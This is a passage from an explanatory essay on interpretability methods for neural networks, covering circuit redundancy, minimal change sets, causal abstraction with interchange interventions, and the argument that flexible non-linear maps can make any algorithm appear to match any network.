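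Chen and colleagues also removed the three connections from the full model. Accuracy stayed above 99% when they removed any one connection but fell to about 31% when they removed any two, so testing the connections one at a time would have suggested that all three were irrelevant. They report finding good circuits that avoid all three connections for each of two sentence patterns separately, but not for the mixed task.

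The main reply to such findings, from Makou and colleagues, is that different circuits may carry out the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to continue a repeated sequence of words, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but each also worked on the other kinds of words. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to come from the search for circuits, which has to choose among interchangeable connections.

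This reply works if we want to know which algorithm a model uses, but not if we want to know which parts produced an output. The circuit we find also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components stay much the same across examples of a task but overlap heavily with circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. A related problem is that swapping in equivalent examples can change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees of stability in response, though a stable result can still be wrong.

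Some reported alternatives are sets that are not sufficient. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from him to the villain, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the question about the hero usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Fewer neurons were often enough, and in one model only four were needed. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 changed the answer, two sets with no neurons in common could each change it.

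Yavuz takes this as evidence that the full group is not a single indispensable unit. It is not evidence of redundancy, however, because these sets are minimal change sets. By the duality between change sets and sufficient sets, any set of neurons sufficient for "Scar" must include at least one from each. The answer is fragile because it can be overturned in two separate ways. This fits Yavuz's finding, which Yavuz calls exploratory, that such sets were more common when the model was less confident.

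### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows where a computation happens but not what the computation is. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed into a framework for interpretability, relates a network's parts to the algorithm they might carry out. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states such that intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network.

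Suppose we think a network makes the lender's decisions by first working out whether an applicant has "backing" (low debt or a guarantor) and then combining this with income. One applicant has adequate income but no backing, and another has backing but inadequate income. This algorithm refuses both, but if we copy the second applicant's value for backing into the first applicant's run, it approves the first applicant. To test the network, we find the neurons that supposedly represent backing, copy their activity in the same way, and check whether the network also approves. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Unlike a test on inputs and outputs, this test can distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function.

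More than one explanation can pass an entailment test. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, some for each algorithm. They count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons they assign to the same algorithm. That seems too strict, because a network could contain an algorithm twice, or check one calculation with another.

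*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves a more damaging result. Researchers often let the map transform a layer's activity before dividing it into variables, because a concept may be spread over many neurons. If the map can be any reversible transformation, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it, at least for swaps of activity that real inputs can produce. The proof assumes that:

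1. the possible inputs can be listed;
2. no layer loses any information about the input;
3. every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
4. the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables;
5. the network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough map can calculate "backing" from it even if the network never does. After a swap, the map can set the layer's activity to whatever makes the later layers give the required answer. The map then does the computing that we credit to the network. Strevens dealt with the same problem in the story of the courtier's sneeze.

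In the paper's experiments, flexible maps perfectly matched an algorithm for the task with names to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps also worked on randomly initialized versions of models too small to learn the task.

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's activity but cannot do much computing. On one of the trained models, the linear maps' accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, as we would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But networks seem to represent some concepts non-linearly, and linear maps would miss those. The paper finds no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

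Another reply is to test the map on new cases. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and the paper compares such a map to extreme overfitting. The flexible maps did badly when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in training. Testing on new cases is a better safeguard than requiring perfect accuracy on familiar sentences, although the same maps did generalize to new sentences built from familiar names.

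Méloux and colleagues consider no longer requiring that an explanation be unique. If two explanations both predict what a network will do and how to change it, an engineer may not care which is true. For people who do care, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter standards, such as accounting for every state of the network and giving a causal reason for each omitted part. The second requirement resembles what Strevens requires of an explanation. It would also make researchers test the backups before leaving them out.
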